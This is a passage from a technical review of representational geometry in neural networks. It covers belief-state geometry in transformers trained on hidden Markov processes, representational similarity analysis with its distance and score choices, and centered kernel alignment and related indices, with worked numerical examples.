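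An observer who starts without knowing the current position in the cycle can pass through 36 different belief states, which form 630 pairs. The researchers fitted the same kind of regression as before and measured the distance between the projected activations for each pair. The predicted distances between true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measured distances (R² = 0.95), while those between next-token predictions accounted for 31% (R² = 0.31). These values correspond to correlations of about 0.97 and 0.56.

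The belief-state and next-token predictions are correlated with each other, so the 0.31 does not mean that the network partly used a next-token geometry. In the Zero-One-Random process, even a perfect belief geometry would have an R² of 0.25 with the next-token distances.

The regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, and worked only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. Their explanation is that the final layer only has to supply the next-token prediction, so it can drop any distinction that does not affect that prediction.

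The joined vector also gives the regression several times as many input variables, and the process can produce at most 512 different ten-token sequences. Shai and colleagues describe shuffled and held-out controls only for Mess3, so the evidence against overfitting is weaker here. The task also doesn't require a linear belief geometry. They cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by setting the weights by hand, which solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without one.

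In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same two predictions on six pretrained language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted each model with 20,000 tokens from an HMM, written as letters such as F and Q, and fitted the regression on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions. On the other 4,000 positions, the regression's R² at the best layer was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and on which of 40 HMMs produced the text.

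As a baseline, Balcells and colleagues predicted the beliefs from the true next-token probabilities instead of the activations. For Mess3 this baseline is perfect, so the activations could not beat it. For two of the three families of HMMs designed for the study, the activations did better, and their advantage closely followed the theoretical one. For the third family, the result depended on the parameters. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the models might represent some other feature from which one can calculate the beliefs. All these tests start from a known HMM, whereas *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches pretrained models for simplexes without a known HMM.

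### Projected distances and raw distances

The R² of 0.95 is for distances measured after a projection, W, that the researchers had fitted to the true beliefs. For activations aᵢ and aⱼ, the projected distance is the length of W(aᵢ − aⱼ), while the raw distance is the length of aᵢ − aⱼ. In the Mess3 experiment, W maps 64 dimensions onto the plane of a triangle, so it discards all differences along 62 independent directions, however large.

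Suppose that a network processing the Zero-One-Random sequence stores the belief exactly in three coordinates, and five times the number of tokens seen so far in a fourth. A regression would give the fourth coordinate a weight of zero and recover the beliefs perfectly. The raw distances look quite different:

| Pair of inputs | Distance between beliefs | Raw distance |
|---|---|---|
| none and 10 | 0.41 | 10.01 |
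| none and 01 | 0.82 | 10.03 |
| 10 and 01 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The two inputs whose beliefs differ most are now the closest together, and the two sets of distances correlate at −0.86 across the three pairs.

If one multiplies all the target beliefs by an invertible matrix B before fitting, least squares returns the projection BW instead of W. This stretches the projected activations in the same way as the targets, so a perfect fit remains perfect. A good match between projected distances and belief distances therefore shows that different beliefs are linearly distinguishable, but not that the network spaces its activations in the predicted way. The match still rules out a network that represents only next-token predictions, because no projection can separate beliefs that such a network maps to the same point.

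A raw RSA would have skipped the regression and compared both sets of predicted distances with the 630 distances in the full activation space. Since this comparison doesn't use the beliefs to choose directions, a high score would mean that differences in belief account for a large share of the differences between activations. A low score could mean either that the belief geometry was missing or that it was small compared with something else, such as position.

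Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) provide this stronger kind of evidence for Mess3 in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They trained single-layer transformers and plotted the leading principal components of the residual stream, which they computed without using the beliefs. The final activations showed the fractal. The activations after attention but before the feed-forward step formed a different fractal, which the researchers could also derive. Attention adds up separate contributions from the earlier tokens, so at this stage each token shifts the belief independently of the others, by an amount that shrinks with its distance from the current position. Under Bayes' rule, each token's effect depends on the belief so far. Comparing the activations with the true beliefs would therefore give different results before and after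 the feed-forward step.

In more natural text, the raw geometry can be much weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a Gemma model write ordinary prose while nudging its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and averaged its activations for each of the eight states, to test how the states themselves are arranged rather than the beliefs about them. The distances between the averages correlated at 0.45 with distances around the ring, and the first two principal components showed the states in the right order.

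Much of this arose because the activations still carried traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. The same effect could produce Park and colleagues' grid. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring disappeared from the first two components. A plane fitted to the predicted order still contained a ring, and the true order fitted better than any of the 2,519 other possible orders, so the order is clearly present. But the plane accounted for only 38% of the variance between the averages, and eight points at equal distances from one another would already give 29%, so the order explains little of the raw distances.

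Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, ran into a related problem when they tried to alter beliefs inside a network. Regressions that predicted beliefs from activations sometimes relied on low-variance directions, which reflected the beliefs but had little effect on the output. They had more success with a regression that predicted activations from beliefs.

### Several hidden processes at once

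Text about the world reflects many things that change at the same time, and a model can represent beliefs about them in two ways. For five independent processes with three hidden states each, a *joint* representation gives a probability to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, which takes 242 dimensions. A *factored* representation keeps a separate belief about each process in its own subspace, at right angles to the other subspaces, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

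The two representations also predict different distances. If an observer is certain of the state of all five processes, any two combinations of states are 1.41 apart in the joint geometry, whether they differ in one process or in all five. In the factored geometry, the squared distances for the separate processes add up, so combinations that differ in one process are 1.41 apart and those that differ in all five are 3.16 apart.

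Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), using three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walk processes. No HMM with finitely many states can generate a Bloch Walk, but the update formula still works if η is a list of three numbers that need not be probabilities. Riechers, Elliott and Shai had already found the predicted geometry for the Bloch Walk in trained transformers, but not in untrained ones, in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025). In the 2026 experiment, each combination of the five outputs became a single, arbitrarily numbered token, so nothing in the text showed that there were five processes.

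The researchers counted how many principal components of the raw activations were needed to cover 95% of the variance. The factored geometry would need 10 and the joint geometry 135. The count began at about 100 and settled at 11 after training, and the subspaces for the five processes were nearly at right angles. A network with a residual stream of 480 numbers, which has room for the joint geometry, gave similar results.

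Counting dimensions requires no fitted projection, but it doesn't test the shape, which the researchers again recovered by regression. Unlike the experiment on Random-Random-XOR, this one cannot distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions, because the beliefs about each process correspond one-to-one with predictions of its next output.

The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become linked, and a factored representation loses information. The networks still went through a stage with about 10 dimensions early in training and used more only later.

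Ehrlich and colleagues extended the prediction to agents that respond to each other's outputs. They proved that if the observer sees all the outputs, the beliefs about two agents can still be kept separate, provided that they start out independent. The predicted geometry is one simplex per agent, one of which must also include that agent's latest output. For a pair with three and two hidden states, this takes 5 dimensions instead of 11. After training, regressions recovered both agents' beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992 on new sequences. In a version with the agents' roles swapped, however, the R² was already at least 0.83 before training, probably because an untrained transformer passes on the most recent tokens, which determine much of the belief.

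In a game of "telephone", each of N agents passed its output to the next. The factored geometry needs 8N dimensions and the joint geometry needs 9ᴺ − 1. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions versus 59,048. With three, four and five agents, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance differed from the factored prediction by at most one. The joint geometry would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components, respectively.

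The theory also predicts that hiding one agent's outputs increases the number of dimensions in the representation, because the beliefs about the two agents then become linked. In another pair of agents, the exact beliefs needed 8 dimensions when all outputs were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden. The trained networks used an average of 16 components when all outputs were visible and 27 or 28 otherwise, depending on which agent's outputs were hidden. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons at the 95% threshold, but not consistently at 80%.

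## Representational similarity analysis: from activations to a score

RSA needs no regression, but its score can depend on the researcher's choice of which activations to record, how to measure the distances between them, and how to compare the resulting distance matrix with the predicted one.

### Which activations to record

The first choice is which layer to score, and many researchers score every one. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether the distances between demographic groups in the activations of Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 layers, match the differences in the groups' opinions. The conditions were 169 combinations of two attributes, such as an age bracket and a political party, and the predicted distances came from the groups' answers to Pew surveys. Robbani scored the residual stream at 33 depths and the separate outputs of 1,024 attention heads and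 32 feed-forward blocks. For all six types of attribute pair, the best head scored higher than the best residual-stream layer. The residual stream is the sum of all these outputs, so a structure that is clear in one head can be faint in the total. The best of 1,024 scores is high partly by luck, but after a correction for this, the heads still scored higher for five of the six types.

Researchers can also use one comparison to choose the layer for another. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) uses 400 trials of an abstract reasoning task, 50 for each of eight patterns. Its predicted matrix has 0 for two trials of the same pattern and 1 for all other pairs. The paper then compares the layer that best matched this matrix with human neural data. Using the same matrix both to choose the layer and to report the result would have inflated the score.

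The second choice is the token position, which must come after the words that define the condition. Robbani used the final token of the prompt. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) compares two positions in the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to trace where the model encodes the colour, shape and location of objects. Another option is to average over several positions. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages over the tokens for the object in each of 36 images, once with a question about its shape and once with a question about its colour. The two questions gave different similarity matrices for the same images.

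### Averaging over prompts

A single prompt is only one way to express a condition. The activation for condition i in prompt template t can be written as

a(i,t) = c(i) + u(t) + e(i,t)

where c(i) depends only on the condition, u(t) only on the template, and e(i,t) is what remains. If every condition appears in the same templates, the average of u(t) is the same for all of them and drops out of the differences between them. The average of e(i,t) shrinks as the number of templates grows. But if June and July appear in different templates, u(t) stays in the difference and looks like a difference between the months.

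The prompt template can contribute much of the similarity between activations. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave language models seven relations between words, such as antonyms and translation, each in three formats. They summed the outputs of the attention heads that had the strongest causal effect on the answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, these sums clustered by format rather than by relation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 among prompts of the same format. If antonyms had appeared only as multiple-choice questions and translations only as open-ended ones, the difference in format would have looked like a difference between the relations.

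Robbani wrote four templates for each group. For combinations of race and religion, the best head scored 0.16 with one template and 0.45 with another. Averaging the activations over all four raised the residual stream's score for these groups from 0.07 to 0.27. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) finds that, in one vision-language model, earlier layers are more sensitive than later ones to how a question is phrased.

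### Centring and the choice of distance

Centring the activations, by subtracting their average from each one, leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged but can greatly change the angles. In Robbani's data, the average activation was 0.95 times as long as a typical one. If all the activations had the same length, their average cosine similarity would be about 0.95², or 0.90. Centring raised the correlation across all groups from 0.19 to 0.30, but lowered it within each of the three attribute types Robbani checked. The gain came from differences in scale between types, so Robbani left the activations uncentred and scored each type separately.

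For two activations x and y, the most common distances are

Euclidean distance = |x − y|

cosine distance = 1 − (x·y) / (|x| |y|)

correlation distance = 1 − r(x,y)

Mahalanobis distance = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

Here |x| is the length of x, and r(x,y) is the Pearson correlation across units, which equals the cosine similarity after subtracting each activation vector's mean over units. This subtraction differs from centring across conditions. Σ is the covariance matrix of the variation between prompts for the same condition, so the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which wording alone causes large differences.

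| Change to the activations | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to all | same | changes | changes | same |
| Rotate the space | same | same | changes | same |
| Multiply all by one positive number | rescaled | same | same | same |
| Multiply each by its own positive number | changes | same | same | changes |
| Add to each its own constant, in every unit | changes | changes | same | changes |
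| Apply an invertible linear map | changes | changes | changes | same |

The Mahalanobis column assumes that one estimates Σ again after the change.

In the four-state case, for example, states 2 and 3 are a Euclidean distance of 6 apart in both networks, but their cosine distance is 1 − 63/√(45 × 117) = 0.13 in the two-unit network and 1 in the three-unit network, where their inner product is zero. State 1 of the two-unit network lies at the origin, so its cosine distance from any other state is undefined.

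The best distance to use depends partly on how the network uses its activations. Before passing the residual stream to a layer, GPT-2 subtracts each activation's average over units and rescales the result, much as correlation distance does. Llama models only rescale, which is closer to cosine distance. Both distances can mislead when activations are very short. Two activations that are mostly noise have a correlation near zero, so their correlation distance is near 1 even if they are almost the same point. Cosine distance has another problem when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, which a later section covers.

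The Mahalanobis distance is hard to compute because it requires an estimate of Σ that has an inverse. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, that takes more than 4,096 prompts. Diedrichsen and colleagues describe a common remedy for brain scans, which is to shrink the off-diagonal entries of the estimate, typically by 20% to 40%. After shrinking, the distance is no longer invariant to rotations and other linear maps.

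### Prompt wording as noise

Brain recordings differ each time a person sees the same picture. A language model gives the same activation each time it reads the same prompt, apart from tiny numerical differences, so if a prediction concerns a fixed set of prompts, ordinary distances are all one needs. Usually, though, the prompts are a sample from the many ways to mention June or July, and another sample would have given different averages. This variation makes squared distances too large on average:

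expected d²(i,j) = true d²(i,j) + (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)/M

where M is the number of independently chosen prompts per condition, and sᵢ² is the variance of condition i's activations across wordings, summed over units. Even two conditions with identical true averages will appear to be some distance apart.

*Cross-validated distances* remove this bias. One splits the prompts for each condition into two independent sets, A and B, and computes

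d²(x,y) = (x_A − y_A) · (x_B − y_B)

Suppose June and July have the same true average, but wording makes their sample averages differ by (2, −1) in set A and by (1, 2) in set B. Each set alone gives a squared distance of 5, while the cross-validated value is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. With other samples, the cross-validated value could be positive or negative. Negative values should be kept, because replacing them with zeros would bring back the bias.

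If the bias is the same for every pair, it doesn't affect correlations between squared distances. But if June has only two prompts and the other months have twenty, all of June's distances will tend to be too large. Correlated errors also distort the matrix. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between the errors of neighbouring conditions. They then used the distances to choose between two theories that each sorted the conditions into two pairs. Ordinary distances favoured the theory that paired neighbours in 76.8% of the simulations, and cross-validated distances favoured it in 50%.

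The price is greater variance. With M sets of prompts, the part of the variance that comes from noise alone is M/(M − 1) times as large as for ordinary distances, or twice as large with two sets. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, reduce it by rewriting the formula as

½[d²(x_A,y_B) + d²(x_B,y_A)] − ½[d²(x_A,x_B) + d²(y_A,y_B)]

Across sets, the first average measures how far apart the two conditions are, and the second measures how far each condition is from itself. Caplette and Lippé add the distances d²(x_A,y_A) and d²(x_B,y_B) to the first average, which made the estimates slightly more reliable on brain recordings.

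Their version requires a random split, which a language-model experiment may not have. If set A contains templates 1 and 2 for every month and set B contains templates 3 and 4, the difference between the two pairs of templates appears in both halves of the original formula and cancels. The distances that their version adds do not include this difference, so its estimate is too low by half the difference's squared length. The original formula is safer for such a design. For correlation distance, no split removes the bias completely, because noise pulls the correlations towards zero.

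### Comparing the two matrices

The comparison uses only the entries above the diagonal. For the four-state arch and the line, the Pearson correlation works out as follows:

| Pair | Line | Minus mean (1.67) | Measured | Minus mean (8.84) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | −0.67 | 6.71 | −2.13 | 1.42 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 0.33 | 10.82 | 1.98 | 0.66 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 1.33 | 12.00 | 3.16 | 4.21 |
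| 2–3 | 1 | −0.67 | 6.00 | −2.84 | 1.89 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 0.33 | 10.82 | 1.98 | 0.66 |
| 3–4 | 1 | −0.67 | 6.71 | −2.13 | 1.42 |

The products add up to 10.27. The squares of the third column add up to 3.33 and those of the fifth to 34.96, so

r = 10.27 / √(3.33 × 34.96) = 0.95

A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the measured distances equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the predicted ones. Pearson correlation therefore suits a prediction on an *interval* scale, which fixes the relative spacing of the distances but not their zero point. Squaring the distances changes their relative spacing and, in this case, lowers the correlation to 0.92.

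The *cosine similarity* between the two lists of distances does not subtract their means. It reaches 1 only if the measured distances are proportional to the predicted ones, so it suits a prediction on a *ratio* scale, where zero means that two conditions coincide. Noise biases measured distances upward and so shifts the zero point, which is why the cosine needs exact or cross-validated distances.

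If the theory predicts only the *order* of the distances, one uses a rank correlation. *Spearman's ρ* replaces each distance with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. *Kendall's τa* compares every two entries of the matrix and asks whether the theory and the activations agree on which is larger:

τa = (agreements − disagreements) / number of comparisons

Six distances form 15 pairs. The line and the arch order 11 of these pairs the same way and none in opposite ways. The other four involve ties, so τa is 11/15, or 0.73. Squaring the distances changes neither rank correlation. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend rank correlations unless there is good reason to expect a linear relationship between predicted and measured distances.

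### Why tied predictions favour τa

Theories that sort conditions into categories predict the same distance for many pairs of conditions. Spearman's ρ can be higher for such a theory than for a more detailed one that is closer to the truth. For example, suppose a detailed theory predicts that six distances have the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, while a coarse theory predicts only that the first three are small and the last three large. If the measured ranks are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4, ρ is about 0.88 for the coarse theory and 0.83 for the detailed one, even though the detailed theory orders 13 of the 15 pairs of distances correctly and the coarse theory orders only 9.

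| Score | Detailed theory | Coarse theory |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Kendall's τa | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| ρa | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The detailed theory is right about 13 of the 15 comparisons and wrong about two. The coarse theory is right about nine and makes no prediction for the other six. Spearman's ρ ranks the coarse theory higher because its formula divides by the spread of the predicted ranks, which ties reduce. τa always divides by 15, so a comparison without a prediction adds nothing to the score. The third score, ρa, is the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties at random. Its simple formula makes it much faster to compute than τa for large matrices, so neuroscientists now generally favour it.

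Ties in the prediction also limit how high a score can go. Opiełka and colleagues used Spearman's ρ to compare the outputs of attention heads for 1,050 prompts with a matrix that marked whether two prompts shared a relation. About 14% of pairs shared one. Even if all of those pairs were more similar than every other pair, ρ would be only about 0.60, and τa about 0.24. This limit doesn't matter for ranking heads against the same prediction, as they did. However, a score of 0.5 here isn't directly comparable to a score of 0.5 for a prediction without ties.

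### Distances that share a condition

The six distances between four states are computed from only four average activations. If an unusual set of prompts shifts the average for state 4, all three distances to state 4 change together, and an ordinary correlation counts this as three separate errors.

The size of the dependence can be derived by assuming that there are no true differences and that the errors e₁, e₂ and so on are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. In any one unit, the difference between states 1 and 2 is e₁ − e₂, and the difference between states 1 and 3 is e₁ − e₃. Each has twice the variance of a single error, and they share e₁, so their correlation is ½. For normally distributed quantities with a mean of zero, the correlation between the squares is the square of the correlation. Squared distances that share a state therefore have a correlation of ¼,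 and those that share no state are uncorrelated, as Diedrichsen and colleagues show.

Let V be the matrix of these correlations, with 1 on the diagonal, 0.25 for two pairs that share a condition, and 0 elsewhere. If d and m are the lists of measured and predicted squared distances, the *whitened* cosine similarity is

dᵀV⁻¹m / √((dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m))

The whitened Pearson correlation first subtracts the mean from each list of distances. Multiplying by V⁻¹ gives less weight to patterns that noise tends to produce. The strongest of these is a shift in all the distances at once, which with 40 conditions has 40 times the variance of most other patterns. V also has to reflect any differences in how much conditions vary between prompts.

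In simulations based on three brain-imaging experiments, whitening substantially improved the choice between theories. Diedrichsen and colleagues had earlier found that ignoring the dependence between distance estimates gave 3% to 12% fewer correct choices than a full likelihood-ratio test. They also prove that the whitened cosine equals linear CKA when the distances are ordinary squared distances and the errors are independent and equally large.

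### A prediction of equal distances

The simplest prediction is that all conditions are equally far apart. The table compares it with the line and the ring as explanations of the arch. For the line and the ring, the predicted distance between two conditions is the number of steps between them.

| Score | Line | Ring | All equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.95 | 0.58 | undefined |
| Spearman | 0.95 | 0.43 | undefined |
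| Kendall's τa | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.983 | 0.960 | 0.965 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

If all the predicted distances are equal, subtracting their mean leaves only zeros, so the Pearson and Spearman correlations become zero divided by zero and are undefined. The cosine similarity is still defined, and equal distances score slightly higher than the ring, so a cosine of 0.96 is no evidence for a ring. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend including the equal-distance prediction as a baseline whenever one uses a whitened cosine, because nearly any theory will score well above zero.

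Correlations can test the equal-distance prediction if several inputs share a condition. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, needed such a test for *neural collapse*. This theory predicts that if a network is trained for a long time to assign each input a single label, inputs with the same label end up at the same point and the points for different labels are equally far apart. They trained small transformers on 800 inputs with eight labels, such as "red circle" and "blue star". Many inputs had the same label, so the predicted similarity was 1 for some pairs and 0 for others, which made the correlation defined. In a rival prediction, similarity was the number of shared attributes, which was 2 for pairs with the same colour and shape, 1 for pairs with only one in common, and 0 for pairs with neither.

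The match with shared attributes rose early in training and then fell, while the match with neural collapse rose later, especially in larger models. The two predictions correlate at 0.71 if all eight labels are equally common, so a fully collapsed network would still score 0.71 on shared attributes. Zhao and colleagues therefore recomputed the attribute score without same-label pairs, and confirmed that similarity between different labels also followed the shared attributes. The neural-collapse prediction is the same for all the remaining pairs, so no correlation can be computed for it.

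### Choosing a distance and a score

The choice of score depends on what the theory predicts, and the choice of distance depends on whether the variation between prompts is independent and equally large for all conditions. Current recommendations from neuroscience combine them as follows:

| Theory predicts | Variation independent and equal | Variation correlated or unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Ordinary distances with ρa | Cross-validated distances with ρa |
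| Ratios | Cross-validated distances with whitened cosine, or ordinary distances with whitened Pearson | Cross-validated distances with whitened cosine |

Mahalanobis is usually the recommended ordinary distance, and its cross-validated version is called *crossnobis*. For ratio predictions, the choice between Pearson correlation and cosine similarity depends on the theories being compared. Two theories might agree on which conditions form clusters but disagree on the ratio of within-cluster to between-cluster distances. If each theory predicts only two different distances, cosine similarity can distinguish them but Pearson correlation cannot.

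Cross-validation needs at least two independent sets of prompts for each condition. If the variation is unequal and there is only one prompt per condition, no score can correct even the order of the distances, so the experiment needs more prompts. More prompts for a language model are much easier to obtain than repeated brain scans.

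## Centered kernel alignment and related indices

Linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a simpler form of the whitened cosine similarity, has become a standard tool for comparing artificial networks. It compares Gram matrices instead of distances, and was developed from a method for scoring kernels against an ideal target. Scoring a kernel this way is close to testing a hypothesis.

### Scoring a kernel against a target

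A *kernel* is a function that gives every pair of items a generalised inner product. Some classifiers learn from the table of these values alone, so their success depends on the choice of kernel. In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed a way to judge a kernel before training a classifier with it. If the label yᵢ is 1 for items in one class and −1 for items in the other, the ideal kernel matrix L has entries yᵢyⱼ. These are 1 for two items of the same class and −1 for two items of different classes. The score of a kernel matrix K is its cosine with L:

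A(K,L) = ⟨K,L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K,L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ = √⟨K,K⟩.

The ideal matrix is a predicted matrix for the hypothesis that the items form two groups, and K can also be the Gram matrix of a network's activations. For example, if we predict that states 1 and 2 of the four-state arch form one group and states 3 and 4 the other, the two-unit network scores 0.31 and the three-unit network 0.84. The distances between states are the same in both networks, but the scores differ because inner products depend on the origin, which is at the average activation in the three-unit network but not in the two-unit network.

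Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) solved this problem in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* by centring both matrices first. In their example, two classes are each concentrated at a single point, and a kernel separates them perfectly. The original score is only 0.71 when the classes are equal in size, while the centred score is 1 for classes of any size. On five real datasets, the centred score of a kernel correlated with the accuracy of the resulting classifier at 0.94 or more. The original score did nearly as well on most of them, but its correlation on one was −0.45. They also report that the earlier proofs linking high alignment to accurate classification were wrong, and they prove similar results for the centred score.

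### Computing linear CKA

Let K be the Gram matrix of the activations, L the predicted Gram matrix, and J the centring matrix from the test for realisable distances. Then

CKA(K,L) = ⟨JKJ, JLJ⟩ / (‖JKJ‖ ‖JLJ‖)

For the arch and the line, the calculation has three steps.

1. Centre both matrices. For the arch, the rows of JKJ are (45, 9, −27, −27), (9, 18, 0, −27), (−27, 0, 18, 9) and (−27, −27, 9, 45). The line places the states at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 after centring, and each entry of JLJ is the product of two of these positions.
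2. Multiply matching entries and add up the products, which gives 441.
3. Divide by the norms, which are 96.9 and 5. The score is 441/(96.9 × 5) = 0.91.

A score of 1 means that the two centred matrices are proportional, so the activations have exactly the predicted shape, up to a shift, a rotation or reflection, and an overall change of scale. The square of a lower score is the share of one matrix's sum of squared entries that the best multiple of the other matrix accounts for. For the line and the arch, that share is 0.91² = 83%.

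The CKA score lies between 0 and 1 if neither centred matrix has negative eigenvalues, but a predicted matrix might have some. For example, suppose the predicted matrix is made by squaring and centring the step counts on the four-state ring. If a network places states 1 and 3 at one point and states 2 and 4 at another, the score is −0.33.

### The independence criterion behind the score

The numerator of CKA, divided by (n − 1)² for n conditions, is the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which statisticians introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. For ordinary inner products,

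HSIC = sum of cov(p,q)² over all units p of one system and all coordinates q of the other

where cov(p,q) is the covariance across conditions. In the arch, the first unit has a covariance of 7 with position on the line and the second unit a covariance of 0, so HSIC is 49. The criterion is zero only if no unit has any linear relationship with any predicted coordinate. Dividing by the norms makes the result independent of scale. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976, and as Tucker's congruence coefficient from 1951.

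The second unit of the arch is not independent of position, however. It is 0 for the end states and 6 for the middle ones, a relationship that covariance misses because it goes up and then down again. A *Gaussian kernel* can detect such relationships. It replaces the inner product with

k(i,j) = exp(−d²(i,j)/2σ²)

where d is the distance between two conditions and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ equal to the median distance on each side, the CKA score between the second unit and the line is 0.24, while linear CKA gives exactly 0. Since the Gaussian kernel needs only distances, one can apply it directly to a predicted distance matrix.

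With a very large σ, Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA. The exponential is then close to 1 − d²/2σ², and centring this expression removes the 1 and leaves the centred inner product divided by σ². Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, show that even the usual bandwidth, the median distance, can be too large. They paired 1,000 points along a spiral with points along an S-shaped curve. CKA with the median bandwidth gave a low score, although the points lay in the same order along both curves. CKA detected the match with a smaller bandwidth, or with the kernel restricted to each point's nearest neighbours. Local versions are not always better, however. In a benchmark of similarity measures, a version that used only neighbours ranked best for image models, while ordinary Gaussian CKA ranked best for language models.

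### How principal components enter the score

One can also write linear CKA in terms of the principal components of the two systems. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of the activations, and uᵢ a vector of length 1 proportional to the conditions' positions along it. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for the prediction. As Kornblith and colleagues show,

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²)

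The term (uᵢ·vⱼ)² measures how similarly two components arrange the conditions. It is 1 if they are perfectly correlated and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The term's weight is proportional to the product of the two components' variances.

The arch has two components, with variances in the ratio 90 to 36. The first runs from left to right and agrees with the line at 0.98. The second is height, whose agreement with the line is 0. The line has a single component, so its variance cancels, and the score is

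(90 × 0.98 + 36 × 0) / √(90² + 36²) = 0.91

Height makes up 29% of the arch's variance but lowers the score only from 0.98 to 0.91, because the variances are squared in the denominator. A few high-variance components can therefore determine the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that linear CKA is sensitive to duplicated units, which increase the variance along a direction without encoding anything new.

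### Why an index should not ignore every linear map

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to find which layers of two networks correspond. An established method was *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of the units in each system so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across conditions. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the mean of the squared correlations can serve as the score. CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map of the activations. This seems reasonable, since a change to the next layer's weights can undo such a map, as in Solinsky and Pakhomov's example.

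Kornblith and colleagues prove that this invariance makes an index useless when a network has at least as many units as there are conditions. If the activations for n conditions are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can turn them into any other n linearly independent activations, so the index must give all such sets the same score. With twelve months and 4,096 coordinates, for example, the CCA score between the activations and the calendar circle will almost always be 1, even after shuffling the month names.

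They also argue that the variance along each direction is informative. In a linear network, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random weights also end up with similar leading components. An index that ignores variance cannot distinguish two networks that agree only on their largest components from two that agree only on their smallest.

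"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compared the indices on ten image classifiers that had the same ten-layer architecture but were trained from different random starting weights. The test was whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another.

| Index | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
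| HSIC, linear | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA, Gaussian, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| CKA, linear | 99.3% |

The advantage depended on the architecture. On transformers trained from different starting weights, every index did reasonably well, and CCA with squared correlations did slightly better than linear CKA. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job.

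CKA has some independent support. In an image classifier eight times deeper than the original, it indicated that more than half the layers were nearly the same as the last one. Kornblith and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the activations at each layer, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### The exact relation to RSA

Centring a table of squared distances, as in the test for realisable distances, gives −2JKJ. The factor −2 cancels in the cosine between two centred tables, so this cosine is exactly linear CKA. Williams (2024) derived this result in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*. The result also holds for Gaussian kernels if one replaces each squared distance with 2 − 2k(i,j).

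Diedrichsen and colleagues had derived linear CKA differently, by whitening squared distances. Any two squared distances that share a condition also share a diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, which makes them correlated. Whitening removes these correlations and leaves the inner product of the two centred Gram matrices. The whitened cosines for the arch in the previous section are therefore also its linear CKA scores.

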